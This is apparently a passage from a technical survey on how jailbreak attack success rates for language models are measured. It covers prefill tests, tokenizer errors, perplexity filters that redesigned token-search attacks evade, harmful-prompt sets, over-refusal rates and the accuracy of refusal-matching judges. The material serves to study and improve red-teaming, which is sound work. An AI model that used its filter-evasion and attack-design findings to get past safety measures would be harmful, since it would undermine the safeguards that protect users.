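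Measuring a prefill in characters has its own problems, because a cut after exactly 100 characters may fall inside a token. If a prefill stops at "ph", the model has to continue from an unusual fragment, and its behaviour may partly reflect that. Cutting at the end of a word avoids most of this problem, and cutting at the end of a sentence is safer still. Character counts are also a poor measure across languages, because a Chinese sentence usually has far fewer characters than its English translation. Counting bytes narrows that gap but doesn't close it. In a multilingual test, it is probably better to cut each translation at the same point in its meaning, for example after the first instruction.

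Converting token counts to characters helps least at the very start of a response, where *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training has most of its effect. If the choice between "I" and "Sure" largely determines whether a model refuses, the length of those words hardly matters. A model makes one choice per token, however long the token is, so token counts show how many chances it had to start refusing, which is useful for studying how safety training works. Character counts show how much harmful text it wrote before it refused.

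Neither count captures everything about depth, and Qi and colleagues acknowledge that it may have other dimensions. The first token isn't always decisive. When Boreiko and colleagues attacked Gemma 7B under a safety prompt, the model often began with the attack's target words and then immediately refused. Whether a model recovers also depends on more than length. When Zhang and colleagues inserted the template's assistant marker again partway through a response, Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate rose above 95%, even after 500 tokens of harmful text. The model could evidently still detect the harm at that depth, although an ordinary prefill test would have recorded a failure.

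### An invisible token at the start of the response

Llama 2 begins every response with a white-space token. The tokenizer doesn't add this token to text that a tester supplies, even with the correct template, so the test code has to insert it. The token usually disappears when software converts the response to text, which makes its absence hard to notice.

Beyer and colleagues measured the effect of leaving the white-space token out of the code. They used an automated attack that searches for text to add to the prompt so that the model is likely to begin its response with a particular phrase. Without the white-space token, the search has to make the model skip a token it almost always writes first, which takes up much of the search effort. They tested both versions of the code on Llama 2 7B Chat with 100 HarmBench prompts, using Meta's template and no system prompt. After 250 search steps,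 the any-of-K ASR was 91% when the code handled the token correctly and 63% when it didn't.

The gap is about five standard errors even if we treat the runs as separate samples, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. The runs used the same weights, prompts and attack method. The faulty code made Llama 2 look safer, but it would not do this for a model whose responses begin directly with a word. A comparison of the two models could therefore favour Llama 2 because of a programming error.

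Tests that send a request and let the model write its whole response avoid this problem, because the model supplies the white space itself. Prefill tests are more exposed to it, since the tester writes the opening. Beyer and colleagues recommend checking by hand, for each model, that the tokens assumed in the code match those the model writes.

### Inputs that a user can produce

An attack that searches over tokens can find a sequence that the tokenizer would never produce from typed text. For example, the attack might place the tokens "ph" and "ishing" side by side, but a tokenizer with a token for the whole word "phishing" may encode that text as one token. The attack may then fail in a product, where the model would receive that one token instead of the two used in the test.

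Beyer and colleagues call a token sequence admissible if a tokenizer can produce it from text that a user submits. In practice, the tester converts the tokens to text, tokenizes that text again and checks that the result is identical:

tokenize(text(x)) = x.

The check has to cover the entire prompt because the last characters of the request can merge with the first characters of the added text. A widely used attack program missed such cases. Admissible sequences also cannot contain control tokens, such as the markers that separate turns in a chat template. Beyer and colleagues found that common implementations, including HarmBench's, often failed to filter out control tokens and other impossible inputs.

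These mistakes don't always change the score much. In the Llama 3.1 experiment described earlier, the stricter filter changed the ASR by only one percentage point. The effect could be larger for another model, because the set of impossible sequences depends on the tokenizer. Boreiko and colleagues acknowledge that a shortcut they used to speed up one of their attacks may have caused a related problem, where the tested tokens differ from those the tokenizer would produce from the text.

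The simplest safeguard, which Beyer and colleagues recommend, is to have the attack program store each attempt as text that a user could send. This restriction suits tests of chat products. Someone who runs open weights on their own computer can feed the model any tokens, so a test of that threat could reasonably relax the restriction.

### Limits on the length of a response

Testers often stop a model after a fixed number of tokens to save time. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found in *HarmBench* that the choice of limit could change an attack success rate by up to 30% under string matching. Earlier papers had used different limits, which the team thought made comparisons between their results "effectively meaningless". The team set the limit at 512 tokens for every model and developed a judge that was less sensitive to length.

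A short token limit can make a model look less safe or more safe than it is, depending on the judge and on how the model writes. If a response opens by agreeing and refuses three sentences later, the limit cuts off the refusal and string matching records a successful attack. A judge that assesses content will record a safe response when the limit cuts off harmful instructions that follow a long warning.

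With the two averages used above, a limit of 512 tokens also allows about 2,050 characters from one model and 1,640 from the other. The 50-token window in which Zhang and colleagues looked for refusals would be 200 characters for one and 160 for the other. A model that started refusing after 60 tokens would count as having failed to recover.

Some researchers fix the number of tokens that the judge reads instead of the number that the tested model writes. If the same judge's tokenizer is used for every model, the judge reads more similar amounts of text from each, although wordy models still have more of their responses cut off. Judging the full response, as Beyer and colleagues recommend, avoids these differences. It also suits models that write out their reasoning, which might use 512 tokens before they start to answer. Testers still need an upper limit, since a model can fail to stop,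 and they could report how many responses reached it.

### Why perplexity is not a common scale

Some attacks add strings of apparent nonsense to a request, while others use fluent sentences. Researchers often measure this difference with perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns low probability to the tokens in a text. If a model needs an average of b bits to encode each token, its perplexity is 2ᵇ. A perplexity of 16 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. A provider can also reject prompts whose perplexity is above some threshold.

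Perplexity depends on the tokenizer because it is an average per token. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a 400-character passage, equivalent to 400 bits in total. The first splits the passage into 100 tokens, so it averages 4 bits per token and has a perplexity of 16. The second splits it into 125 tokens, so it averages 3.2 bits per token and has a perplexity of about 9. The second model's perplexity is lower only because its tokenizer splits the passage into more tokens.

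Dividing by characters instead of tokens would give both models in this example the same score, one bit per character. It wouldn't produce a common standard of fluency, because the models were also trained on different text. A model trained on a lot of computer code will assign code a lower perplexity than one trained on little. A filter that uses each model's own perplexity therefore allows different attacks against different models.

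Boreiko and colleagues replace these separate scales with one N-gram model, a table of how often short sequences occur. They use pairs of neighbouring tokens (N = 2) from a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text. The units are Llama 2 tokens, not words, and the same table applies whichever model is under attack. If C counts occurrences, the probability that token b follows token a is

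P(b | a) = C(a, b) / C(a),

after adding 1 to the count of every possible pair so that an unseen pair doesn't get a probability of zero. For a window of eight tokens, which contains seven pairs, the perplexity is

PPL = [ 1/P(w₂ | w₁) × 1/P(w₃ | w₂) × … × 1/P(w₈ | w₇) ]^(1/7).

The filter slides this window along the prompt and rejects the prompt if the window's perplexity is too high. The team set the threshold at 38,276, which 99.9% of windows from ordinary text pass. This is very lenient, since picking tokens uniformly at random from Llama 2's vocabulary would correspond to a perplexity of 32,000. Longer sequences made the filter worse, because too many of them never occur even in a trillion tokens.

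The filter is part of a threat model, a statement of what an attacker can do. The attacker sends one message and can't write a prefill, change the template or remove the system prompt. Boreiko and colleagues also count the computing operations needed to create each attack. They estimate the operations for reading or writing text as

2 × number of tokens × number of model parameters,

and count a backward pass, the extra calculation that some attacks need, as twice that amount. The total includes any helper models that the attack uses.

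### How the common filter changed the comparison

Boreiko and colleagues tested five attacks on ten models, using 300 HarmBench requests. The models, all now old, have 1 to 13 billion parameters. Six are Llama models from versions 2 to 3.2, two are Gemma models, and the other two are Starling 7B and Vicuna 13B. The table shows average ASRs without the filter, with it, and after the team redesigned each attack to get past it.

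| Type of attack | No filter | Filter, original attack | Filter, redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search over added tokens | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.82 |
| Gradient-guided search over added tokens | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Evolving a passage before the request | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Adding likely tokens one at a time | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Rewriting by another language model | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

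The 0.01 is an average of the paper's own figures for the ten models; the paper prints 0.09, apparently by mistake.

The two redesigned token searches recovered most of their success against the filter and still had the highest averages. This reverses the conclusion suggested by the original attacks, that fluent attacks are the serious threat and token searches are impractical. The random search has an advantage in this comparison because the judge could assess up to ten of its candidates per request, so its score is closer to an any-of-10 ASR than a one-shot ASR.

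The filter also widened the differences in ASR between models. Without it, the random search had an ASR between 0.94 and 0.98 on eight of the ten models, which made them almost impossible to rank. With the filter and the redesigned attack, the ASRs for those eight ranged from 0.80 to 0.96. Llama 2 7B's ASR fell from 0.82 to 0.63, while the newer Llama 3.1 8B's fell only from 0.97 to 0.96. The team concludes that the oldest Llama generation was the most robust, but Llama 2 13B had an ASR of 0.91, higher than Llama 3 8B's 0.80. Every model received Llama 2's safety prompt, which may have suited the Llama 2 models best.

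Boreiko and colleagues compared this filter with one based on the model's own perplexity, using 50 requests on Llama 2 7B. The random search had an ASR of 0.62 against both. Getting past the second filter took about 4.5 times as many operations, mostly because the attacker had to run the model to check each attempt. With a fixed computing budget, that filter could therefore look safer just because testing it takes more computation. They consider this a false sense of security, though the cost might deter a real attacker with little money.

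### What the N-gram measure misses

A prompt can pass the filter and still be nonsense, because the filter checks only which tokens tend to follow each other. The redesigned attacks produced mostly common words that didn't form sensible sentences. A stricter threshold would catch more of these attacks. With a threshold that 95% of ordinary text passes, the team struggled to get an ASR above 25% on Llama 2 7B using the random search, but a filter that rejects 5% of ordinary text might be unacceptable in a product.

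The filter also works unevenly across languages. When the team translated the 300 unaltered HarmBench requests, the filter rejected 69% of them in Finnish, 38% in French and 29% in German, compared with 0.3% in English. It rejected none in Chinese or Korean, probably because Llama 2's small vocabulary splits many of their characters into separate bytes, and pairs of bytes recur often enough to pass the filter. The lack of rejections therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the filter models those languages well. Using a common tokenizer puts every model on the same scale, but that scale suits some languages much better than others.

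Counting operations measures only part of an attacker's effort. A ready-made jailbreak copied from a website counts as zero operations, however much work went into writing it. Two of the five attacks start from prepared text, so their totals are too low for the same reason. The count also excludes human labour and the risk that a provider will notice repeated attempts.

Model size also complicates comparisons of effort. Processing 1,000 tokens takes about 13.5 trillion operations with Llama 2 7B and 2.5 trillion with Llama 3.2 1B. An attacker with a fixed amount of computation can therefore process more than five times as many tokens with the smaller model, and the larger one may seem harder to break only because it needs more computation per token. The number of tokens in the formula also depends on the tokenizer, which is appropriate here because splitting a prompt into more tokens increases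 the computation needed to process it.

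## Harmful-prompt sets

The requests that testers choose can change an ASR even more than the template or the tokenizer. In the fine-tuning study described earlier, the original 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat produced at most one successful response to the 520 requests in AdvBench. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the comparison of 17 attack methods, reported an ASR of 31% for the same model on 160 unaltered questions of its own. The two teams used different judges and settings, but the questions probably explain most of the gap.

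### The main sets

Beyer and colleagues list the sizes of commonly used harmful-prompt sets. Some sets also include harmless prompts to test whether a model refuses too much.

| Set | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | 0 | Written by a language model, with no subject categories |
| HarmBench | 400 | 0 | Includes 100 prompts about copyright |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 0 | Six subject categories with at least 50 prompts each |
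| JBB-Behaviors | 100 | 100 | Overlaps with AdvBench |
| MaliciousInstruct | 100 | 0 | Written by a language model |
| CoCoNot | 3,528 | 1,306 | Includes requests that some developers permit |
| XSTest | 200 | 250 | Harmless prompts that look dangerous, and ambiguous harmful ones |

AdvBench aims to cover content that developers generally prohibit, but its quality is uneven. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, counted 24 prompts that ask for bomb-making instructions, nearly 5% of the set. One weakness of MaliciousInstruct is that it includes a prompt about marijuana edibles, which are legal in many places, and GPT-4 readily answered it.

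Souly and colleagues built StrongREJECT to avoid such faults. They compared the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the hosting company DeepInfra, and chose six categories that all five prohibit: illegal goods and services, non-violent crimes, hate and harassment, disinformation, violence, and sexual content. About 70% of the prompts are new, 10% come from AdvBench, and the rest are from other earlier collections. Every prompt has a factual answer that a person with internet access could write within an hour, so responses are easy to check and safe to publish. This requirement also excludes requests for hard-to-find expert knowledge, which may be the most dangerous kind.

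Some of HarmBench's prompts are more open to dispute, such as those about copyright. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) notes that people can disagree about whether a response is harmful when a model only paraphrases a protected text. CoCoNot is far larger than the others, but some developers consider some of its "harmful" requests acceptable. Beyer and colleagues also welcome AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, as a step towards larger sets.

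### Why scores on different sets don't match

Chu and colleagues sorted a random sample of 100 AdvBench prompts by subject. Illegal activities, physical harm and malicious software accounted for 62 of them, while political activities and unauthorized professional advice had one each. Their own set has ten questions in each of 16 categories. Across nine models, the average ASR for the unaltered questions ranged from 3% for illegal activities to 94% for AI usage disclosure, which covers hiding from people that they are dealing with a machine.

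These figures allow a rough estimate of how much the subject mix matters. The 16 category rates average 41% with equal weights, but about 10% when weighted by each category's share of the AdvBench sample, leaving out two prompts from a category that Chu and colleagues did not test. Both calculations use the same models, settings and judge. The estimate assumes that AdvBench prompts are as hard as Chu's questions on the same subject, which is unlikely to be exactly right.

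Difficulty varies within a set too. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that nobody calibrates it across subjects, so a set's hate speech prompts may be much harder for a model to handle safely than its adult content prompts. A higher ASR on one subject is therefore poor evidence that the model is weaker there. They would accept the comparison if the prompts came from real conversations, because the ASRs would measure how often each kind of failure happens in use.

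The way researchers select prompts also affects difficulty. Souly and colleagues kept only prompts that the latest models from leading developers refused. Those models should therefore have ASRs near zero on the unaltered prompts, and differences between them should appear mainly under attack. A model outside this group could look worse by comparison, because nobody removed the prompts it would have answered.

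Repetitive wording makes a set less informative. A model that answers one of AdvBench's 24 bomb prompts will probably answer many of the others, so a single weakness could add more than four percentage points to its ASR. Adding prompts doesn't necessarily help. HarmfulQA is one of the larger sets, but Beyer and colleagues found it highly repetitive. For example, 20 of its prompts follow the same sentence pattern.

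Most sets contain only short, single requests in English. Beyer and colleagues think this narrow range helps explain why simple changes, such as translating a request, can get past safety training. An ASR measured in English is weak evidence about safety in other languages. Translating the prompts only partly solves this, because judges are also trained mostly on English examples and models differ in the languages they can handle.

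Researchers often test only part of a prompt set, usually to save computation. With default settings, one common search attack runs the model 256,000 times for a single prompt. Beyer and colleagues cite evaluations with 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts, and say that papers often explain the selection poorly or not at all. Some researchers keep the harder prompts, which would tend to lower the ASR, while others remove poor ones, which could move it either way.

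Two papers that report results on HarmBench may have tested different requests. A result may refer to all 400 prompts, to the 300 that don't concern copyright, or to the first 100, as in the template experiment by Beyer and colleagues. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) lists HarmBench with 602 prompts.

Beyer and colleagues suggest that each new set should come with a small, fixed subset for quick experiments, but that main claims should rest on the full set. They acknowledge a counterargument from tests of general knowledge, where 100 carefully chosen questions reliably approximated the score on more than 15,000. It isn't clear that this would work for safety, because the prompts that best separate models under one attack may not do so under another.

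### An audit of 160 questions

Chouldechova and colleagues examined Chu's questions more closely because models answered so many of them without any attack. ASRs on the unaltered questions ranged from 31% for Llama 2 7B Chat to 52% for Vicuna 7B, so either these models were very unsafe or many of the questions weren't harmful.

Chu's team merged the usage policies of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft into 16 categories, and two people checked that each question violated the policy for its category. The auditors disagreed with many of these judgments. For example, the adult-content questions asked for tips on using adult dating apps and how adult websites charge subscribers. Answering these would not violate the companies' policies under any reasonable reading.

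The auditors then assessed each of the ten questions on political activities against the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force during the original study. That version prohibited political campaigning and lobbying, including campaign materials aimed at specific demographic groups. They found one question whose answer would clearly violate the policy, seven that were borderline, and two that were harmless.

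Many of the ten questions ask whether a model can do something but don't name a candidate or cause. One asks about campaign materials for various demographic groups but doesn't mention politics. Llama 3 treated it as a marketing question and asked for more details. Only one question, about targeting undecided voters, was a clear violation, and Llama 3 refused it.

Chu and colleagues reported that attacks succeeded on more than 80% of the political questions with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's explicit ban. They suggest that the people who trained the models paid less attention to categories that seem less harmful, or that developers accepted some violations to keep the models useful. Both explanations hold only if answering breaks the rules, and the audit makes that doubtful for most of these questions. However, the audit includes detailed verdicts on only ten of the 160 questions, and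 several of the borderline verdicts depend on how broadly one reads OpenAI's ban on "facilitating" political campaigning.

Chu's results under attack also suggest that many of the questions were harmless. An attack should make a model more likely to answer, but Llama 3.1 8B's ASR fell from 39% on the plain questions to an average of 26% over 17 attacks. On AI usage disclosure, it fell from 100% to 41%. Chu and colleagues think the model refused because it recognised the attack text. This would make sense if the questions themselves gave it little reason to refuse, although some attacks also encode the question in ways a small model may not understand.

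Harmless questions in a harmful-prompt set can change how models rank as well as raise their scores. Suppose that 30% of a set is harmless and that the judge counts every answer as a success. One model answers all the harmless questions and 5% of the harmful ones, so its ASR is 33.5%. A second model answers 40% of the harmless questions and 15% of the harmful ones, so its ASR is 22.5%. The second model looks safer even though it answers three times as many harmful questions.

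### Whose policy defines harm

The audit judged the political questions by OpenAI's policy, but Chu and colleagues tested models from several developers. In their comparison of five policies, only OpenAI's and Microsoft's named political activities, so Llama 3 may be behaving as Meta intended if it writes a campaign speech. However, a policy may still prohibit an activity it doesn't name, through a general ban on illegal use.

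Beyer and colleagues define robustness by the behaviour a model's developer wants, so the ideal test would judge each model by its developer's rules. Because writing a separate prompt set for every developer is impractical, they propose keeping only content that most or all developers consider harmful. This avoids counting permitted behaviour as a failure.

Even when the companies agree on a category, someone still has to check each prompt, because a particular question may not break the rule. In Chu's data, only seven of the 16 tested categories appear in all five policies. Restricting the set to those seven lowers the average ASR for unaltered questions from 41% to 30%. Most of the remaining successes come from two categories, impersonation (88% ASR) and well-being infringement (79%), which covers advice on matters such as housing and personal finance.

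The proposal also can't show whether OpenAI's models keep to a ban that most other companies don't have. It gives less weight to harms that people in different regions judge differently. When Chu and colleagues asked three annotators educated in Asia, America and Europe to classify the 16 categories, they unanimously classified only four as violations of general moral principles. If developers drop a prohibition, the common set also shrinks, and the resulting ASRs no longer cover that behaviour.

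Researchers may be unable to test a category of content even when every policy bans it. All five policies ban content that endangers children, but Chu and colleagues removed this category after OpenAI warned them that submitting such material is prohibited whatever the purpose.

The common set still seems fairer for ranking models from different developers, because a set that combines everyone's rules penalises developers for behaviour they chose to allow. A company choosing a model for its own product may need extra prompts based on its own rules, as a bank does if it must not give customers tailored investment advice.

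### Training on the test

Once a set is public, its prompts can end up in a model's training data, on purpose or by accident. Beyer and colleagues explain that a model trained on prompts and target phrases like those in the test will look more robust than it is. The model does refuse the test prompts, but this doesn't show how it would handle unfamiliar requests.

R2D2, a model that the HarmBench team trained to resist a search attack, illustrates the problem. According to Beyer and colleagues, it held up relatively well against other attacks that aimed for the set's target phrases. It remained vulnerable when another language model rewrote the request, an attack that depends much less on those phrases. Testing only with attacks that aimed for the phrases would have overstated its robustness.

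Switching to another set may not remove the contamination. A tenth of StrongREJECT comes from AdvBench, JBB-Behaviors overlaps with it, and Chu's team drew on it for some of their 160 questions. Training on AdvBench could therefore improve a model's results on all three sets.

Beyer and colleagues recommend separate, predefined sets for training and testing, with new test prompts at regular intervals, perhaps every quarter. New prompts may be easier or harder than the old ones, so tracking a trend would also require running earlier models on the new prompts. This is impossible for commercial models that their developers have withdrawn.

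### Openings that suit some models better than others

Many sets pair each prompt with a target opening, the first words of a response that complies. Almost all the target openings in HarmBench begin with "Sure, here". Many search attacks are designed to make the model produce the target opening, and some prefill tests insert it at the start of the model's response.

Some models often begin a helpful response with "Sure", while others almost never do. One can measure how unnatural an opening is for a model by its loss, which is high when the model gives the words a low probability. For an opening of m tokens, t₁ to tₘ, the average loss is

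loss = −(1/m) × Σ ln P(tᵢ | request, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁).

A model that begins half its responses with "Sure" has a loss of 0.69 on that token, while a model that does so once in a thousand responses has a loss of 6.9. An attack on the second model has to overcome this difference in style as well as any safety training.

Beyer and colleagues tested this with a harmless request for a blog post about using a programming library. They measured each model's loss on an opening that began "Sure, here's a blog post", for the whole phrase and for its first token. The losses differed between models, whereas a neutral opening would have produced similar losses. Several versions with extra safety training had extremely high losses, probably because that training had involved similar openings.

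None of these models had a safety reason to refuse the blog post, so the high losses reflect a tendency to avoid a particular phrase. An attack that relies on the phrase would make such models look more robust than they are. The experiment used only one request, which limits how far the result generalises. Average loss per token is also hard to compare between models with different tokenizers, but this doesn't affect a comparison between a model and its own safety-trained version, which normally share a tokenizer.

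Attacks work better when they use an opening that is natural for the model being tested, so a fair comparison may need a different opening for each model.

### Whether different sets rank models alike

Changing the prompt set can change the order of models as well as their scores. *RSI Arena* (2026) used StrongREJECT and another safety test, FORTRESS, to compare models that AI agents had trained from a common base model. NVIDIA Instruct, a comparison model, refused 99% of the harmful StrongREJECT requests, so no model could do much better. On FORTRESS, seven models had a lower risk score than NVIDIA Instruct.

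Wang (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found closer agreement between scores on StrongREJECT prompts under three attack templates and scores on AgentHarm, which tests whether a model acting as an agent will carry out harmful tasks. The correlation across 19 models was 0.72 after adjusting for general knowledge. Some agreement is expected because both tests measure compliance with harmful requests.

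Agreement was much weaker between tests of different kinds of failure. Wang found that the same 18 models ranked differently on three agent-safety benchmarks. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compared 12 models on four benchmarks and reported a Kendall's W of 0.10, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on two of the benchmarks, including AgentHarm, but the safest on AgentDojo, which tests resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

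These agent benchmarks are only indirect evidence about sets of chat prompts. Correlations between benchmarks can also depend on how many models are tested. With seven models, Wang found a correlation of −0.64 between AgentHarm and R-Judge, which tests whether models recognise unsafe behaviour in records of other agents. That suggested a trade-off between the two abilities, but the correlation was 0.02 with 18 models. An apparent agreement or conflict between two prompt sets could also disappear with more models if it is based on only a few.

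### Refusals of harmless prompts

A model that refused every request would have an ASR of zero but be useless. Evaluations therefore need to report over-refusal, the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses, alongside ASR. In *RSI Arena*, the model with the lowest FORTRESS risk refused 22.8% of harmless prompts, compared with 2.4% for NVIDIA Instruct.

XSTest uses harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about stabbing a balloon to make it pop. Beyer and colleagues prefer such clear cases to ambiguous ones, such as a user asking for an email that resembles a phishing attempt to learn the warning signs. Refusing the email request might follow the developer's rules, so it isn't good evidence of over-refusal. They also recommend CoCoNot's 1,306 harmless prompts, which are similar to those in XSTest. Over-refusal tests take little compute because each prompt needs only one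 response and no attack.

Small prompt sets can leave it unclear whether one model is better than another at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. OpenAI researchers reported in 2024 that reasoning models such as o1 refused more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones than earlier models did. Beyer and colleagues compared o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old models, by estimating the underlying counts from a published chart.

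| Test | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses on StrongREJECT | 274 of 313 (87.5%) | 247 of 313 (78.9%) | 0.004 |
| Harmless XSTest prompts not refused | 232 of 250 (92.8%) | 222 of 250 (88.8%) | 0.12 |

By these estimates, the public sets support the first half of the claim but not the second. The same four-point gap would be clearly significant on CoCoNot's 1,306 harmless prompts, at about 3.5 standard errors. Beyer and colleagues add that OpenAI's larger internal sets supported the overall conclusion, but outsiders can't check this because those sets aren't public.

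Over-refusal rates don't reveal every misleading ASR. The base model in *RSI Arena* had a low risk score on FORTRESS because it seldom answered coherently. It refused only 61% of harmful requests on StrongREJECT, but its other answers were seldom useful, so it scored just 16.9 for harmful help, compared with 43.6 for the model a Gemini agent trained. A test of ordinary usefulness would show that the base model's low scores came from incompetence.

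## Refusal string matching and model-based judges

Some responses neither refuse nor help, like many of the base model's answers in *RSI Arena*. One judge may count such a response as a successful attack while another doesn't, even if both work as their designers intended, because they define success differently. Four definitions are common:

- non-refusal: the response contains no refusal phrase;
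- compliance: the model did what the request asked, or clearly tried to;
- policy violation: the response contains something that a stated policy prohibits, whether or not it answers the request;
- usefulness: the response would help someone who had the harmful aim behind the request.

Under all four definitions, a plain refusal counts as a failed attack and a complete, correct set of harmful instructions counts as a successful one. The definitions give different results when a response is vague, off-topic or incompetent, so ASRs based on different definitions estimate different quantities.

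Some judges combine different definitions in a single rating. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) had GPT-4 rate responses from 1 to 10, with the top rating requiring both a full violation of ethical, legal or safety guidelines and a comprehensive answer. A middle rating could therefore mean a mild violation or an incomplete answer.

### How string matching works

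The tester writes a list of refusal phrases, and software searches each response for them, usually ignoring capitalization. If it finds none, it records a successful attack. Some versions search the whole response, while others, such as the one in *AutoDAN* (2023), check only how the response begins. Chu and colleagues also describe versions that look for signs of agreement, such as "sure".

Refusal string matching assumes that models refuse in a few stock phrases. *AutoDAN* gives "I'm sorry" for Vicuna, "As a responsible AI" for Llama 2 and "Sorry, but I can't" for GPT-4. A list based on one model's refusals can miss another's, and *JailbreakEval* (2024), a survey of judging methods, found that each study used its own list. The 30 phrases in *PandaGuard* (2025) include "Hello!" and "As an", so a harmful answer that opens with "Hello!" or "As an example" counts as a refusal.

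Suppose a user asks for a fake review accusing a rival restaurant of food poisoning. The tester searches for "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "As an AI" anywhere in these four invented responses:

1. "Let's leave that restaurant out of it. An honest advert for your own food would work better."
2. "I'm sorry to hear business is slow. Here's the review: 'I ate at the Blue Door on Friday and was ill all weekend.'"
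3. "Sourdough gets its flavour from wild yeast and bacteria, so feed the starter regularly."
4. "Sure! This review will put people off. Say what went wrong, add some details and finish strongly."

The table shows the verdict each type of judge should give if it applies its definition correctly.

| Response | Non-refusal (string matching) | Compliance | Policy violation | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
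| 1. Refusal in unlisted words | Success | Failure | Failure | None |
| 2. Fake review after an apology | Failure | Success | Success | High |
| 3. Off-topic reply | Success | Failure | Failure | None |
| 4. Vague "yes" | Success | Failure, if vague attempts don't count | Depends on the policy | Very low |

String matching disagrees with a strict compliance judge on all four examples, raising the ASR in three cases and lowering it in one. The examples show how string matching can fail but not how often it does.

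### Error rates of string matching

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) compared six judges with the majority vote of three experts, who agreed with each other about 95% of the time. The test used 200 responses to attack prompts and 100 harmless examples from XSTest. The table includes the share of all 300 responses that each judge labelled harmful, which follows from the judge's error rates. The experts labelled 37% harmful.

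| Judge | Agreement with experts | True positive rate | False positive rate | Share labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | 56.0% | 90.9% | 64.2% | 74% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 39.1% | 9.0% | 20% |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 87.3% | 26.8% | 49% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 89.1% | 13.2% | 41% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 90.9% | 10.0% | 40% |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.7% | 94.5% | 11.6% | 42% |

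String matching agreed with the experts less than 63% of the time, which would be the agreement rate of a judge that labelled every response harmless. String matching labelled twice as many responses harmful as the experts did.

*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* found a similar gap on 100 responses, with 62% agreement for string matching and 92% for GPT-4. In both tests, string matching missed the same share of harmful responses as GPT-4 (9.1% and 13.2%), so harmful answers that contain an apology seem to be a small problem. The gap came from harmless responses that string matching counted as harmful because they lacked a listed refusal phrase.

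String matching does better when a model either refuses in stock words or answers the question properly. *Leveraging the Context through Multi-Round Interactions for Jailbreaking Attacks* (2024) compared it with human evaluation in seven tests of one attack. The string-matching ASR was never lower than the human-judged ASR and was at most eight percentage points higher. String matching is also reasonable when the goal is to measure refusal itself, as in a test of over-refusal, provided someone has checked the phrase list against a sample of each model's responses. It works poorly at high temperatures or with attacks that garble the output, because it counts incoherent text as a success, as it did in the repeated-sampling experiment by Nguyen and colleagues.

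Some researchers use string matching to remove obvious refusals and send only the remaining responses to a model-based judge, which saves money. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) still uses refusal patterns alongside a model judge. If string matching removes a harmful answer because it begins with "sorry", the model-based judge can't correct the mistake because it never receives the answer.

### Classifiers trained to judge responses

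*JailbreakEval* surveys about 90 papers from the early years of jailbreak research. These papers used four kinds of judge: people, string matching, trained text classifiers and general chat models. String matching was the second most common, at 23.1%, and chat models became widely used as judges in 2024. According to the survey, chat models require less human labour than manual annotation and are more accurate than string matching.

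Mazeika and colleagues built the HarmBench classifier by fine-tuning Llama 2 13B Chat. It labels each response yes or no, depending on whether the response is an instance of the requested behaviour. A clear attempt is enough, so a response containing malicious code can count as a success even if the code doesn't work. The team chose this standard to separate a model's safety training from its general ability. The instructions, reproduced in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026), exclude vague or very short responses and require actual code when the request is for code. Another version, in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024), adds that a harmful answer is still harmful if it includes warnings.

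HarmBench uses a stricter standard for its 100 copyright prompts. Software compares the response with chunks of the original text, and the attack counts as successful only if the response reproduces that text. An attack success rate (ASR) over all 400 text prompts therefore combines two definitions of success.

To train the classifier, the team first had people label 600 responses and adjusted GPT-4's instructions until its labels closely matched the human ones. In each round, they collected 10,000 to 15,000 responses and had both GPT-4 and the Llama classifier label them. They added the responses on which the two disagreed to the training data, then retrained the classifier from the original Llama model. After 15 rounds, the classifier agreed with the human labels 93.2% of the time.

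That figure is probably optimistic because the team used the same 600 responses to tune the GPT-4 instructions and to track progress. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) reports only 82.5% agreement for the classifier on HarmBench's human-labelled set, and Chao and colleagues found 78.3% on their own data. Chao and colleagues' figure may be lower partly because their data uses a different definition of success, but this can't explain why the two results on HarmBench's own labels differ.

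Mazeika's team also tested judges on three kinds of unusual response, two of which resemble the invented examples above. The figures are the percentage of responses each judge labelled correctly.

| Judge | Refuses, then complies | Harmless and off-topic | Harmful, but answers another request |
|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | 45.2% | 28.2% | 35.2% |
| Llama Guard | 50.8% | 99.0% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4 with an earlier prompt | 89.0% | 100% | 78.7% |
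| HarmBench classifier | 95.7% | 98.0% | 93.4% |

Llama Guard is Meta's classifier for safety risks in prompts and responses. Its 72.8% in the last column partly reflects its purpose, because a policy judge should flag harmful text even if the user asked for something else. That doesn't explain why it missed most of the harmful responses in Chao's test, where its true positive rate was 39%. Its policy may not have covered some of them, or it may have failed to recognise them. Llama Guard 2, built on a newer base model, reached 89%.

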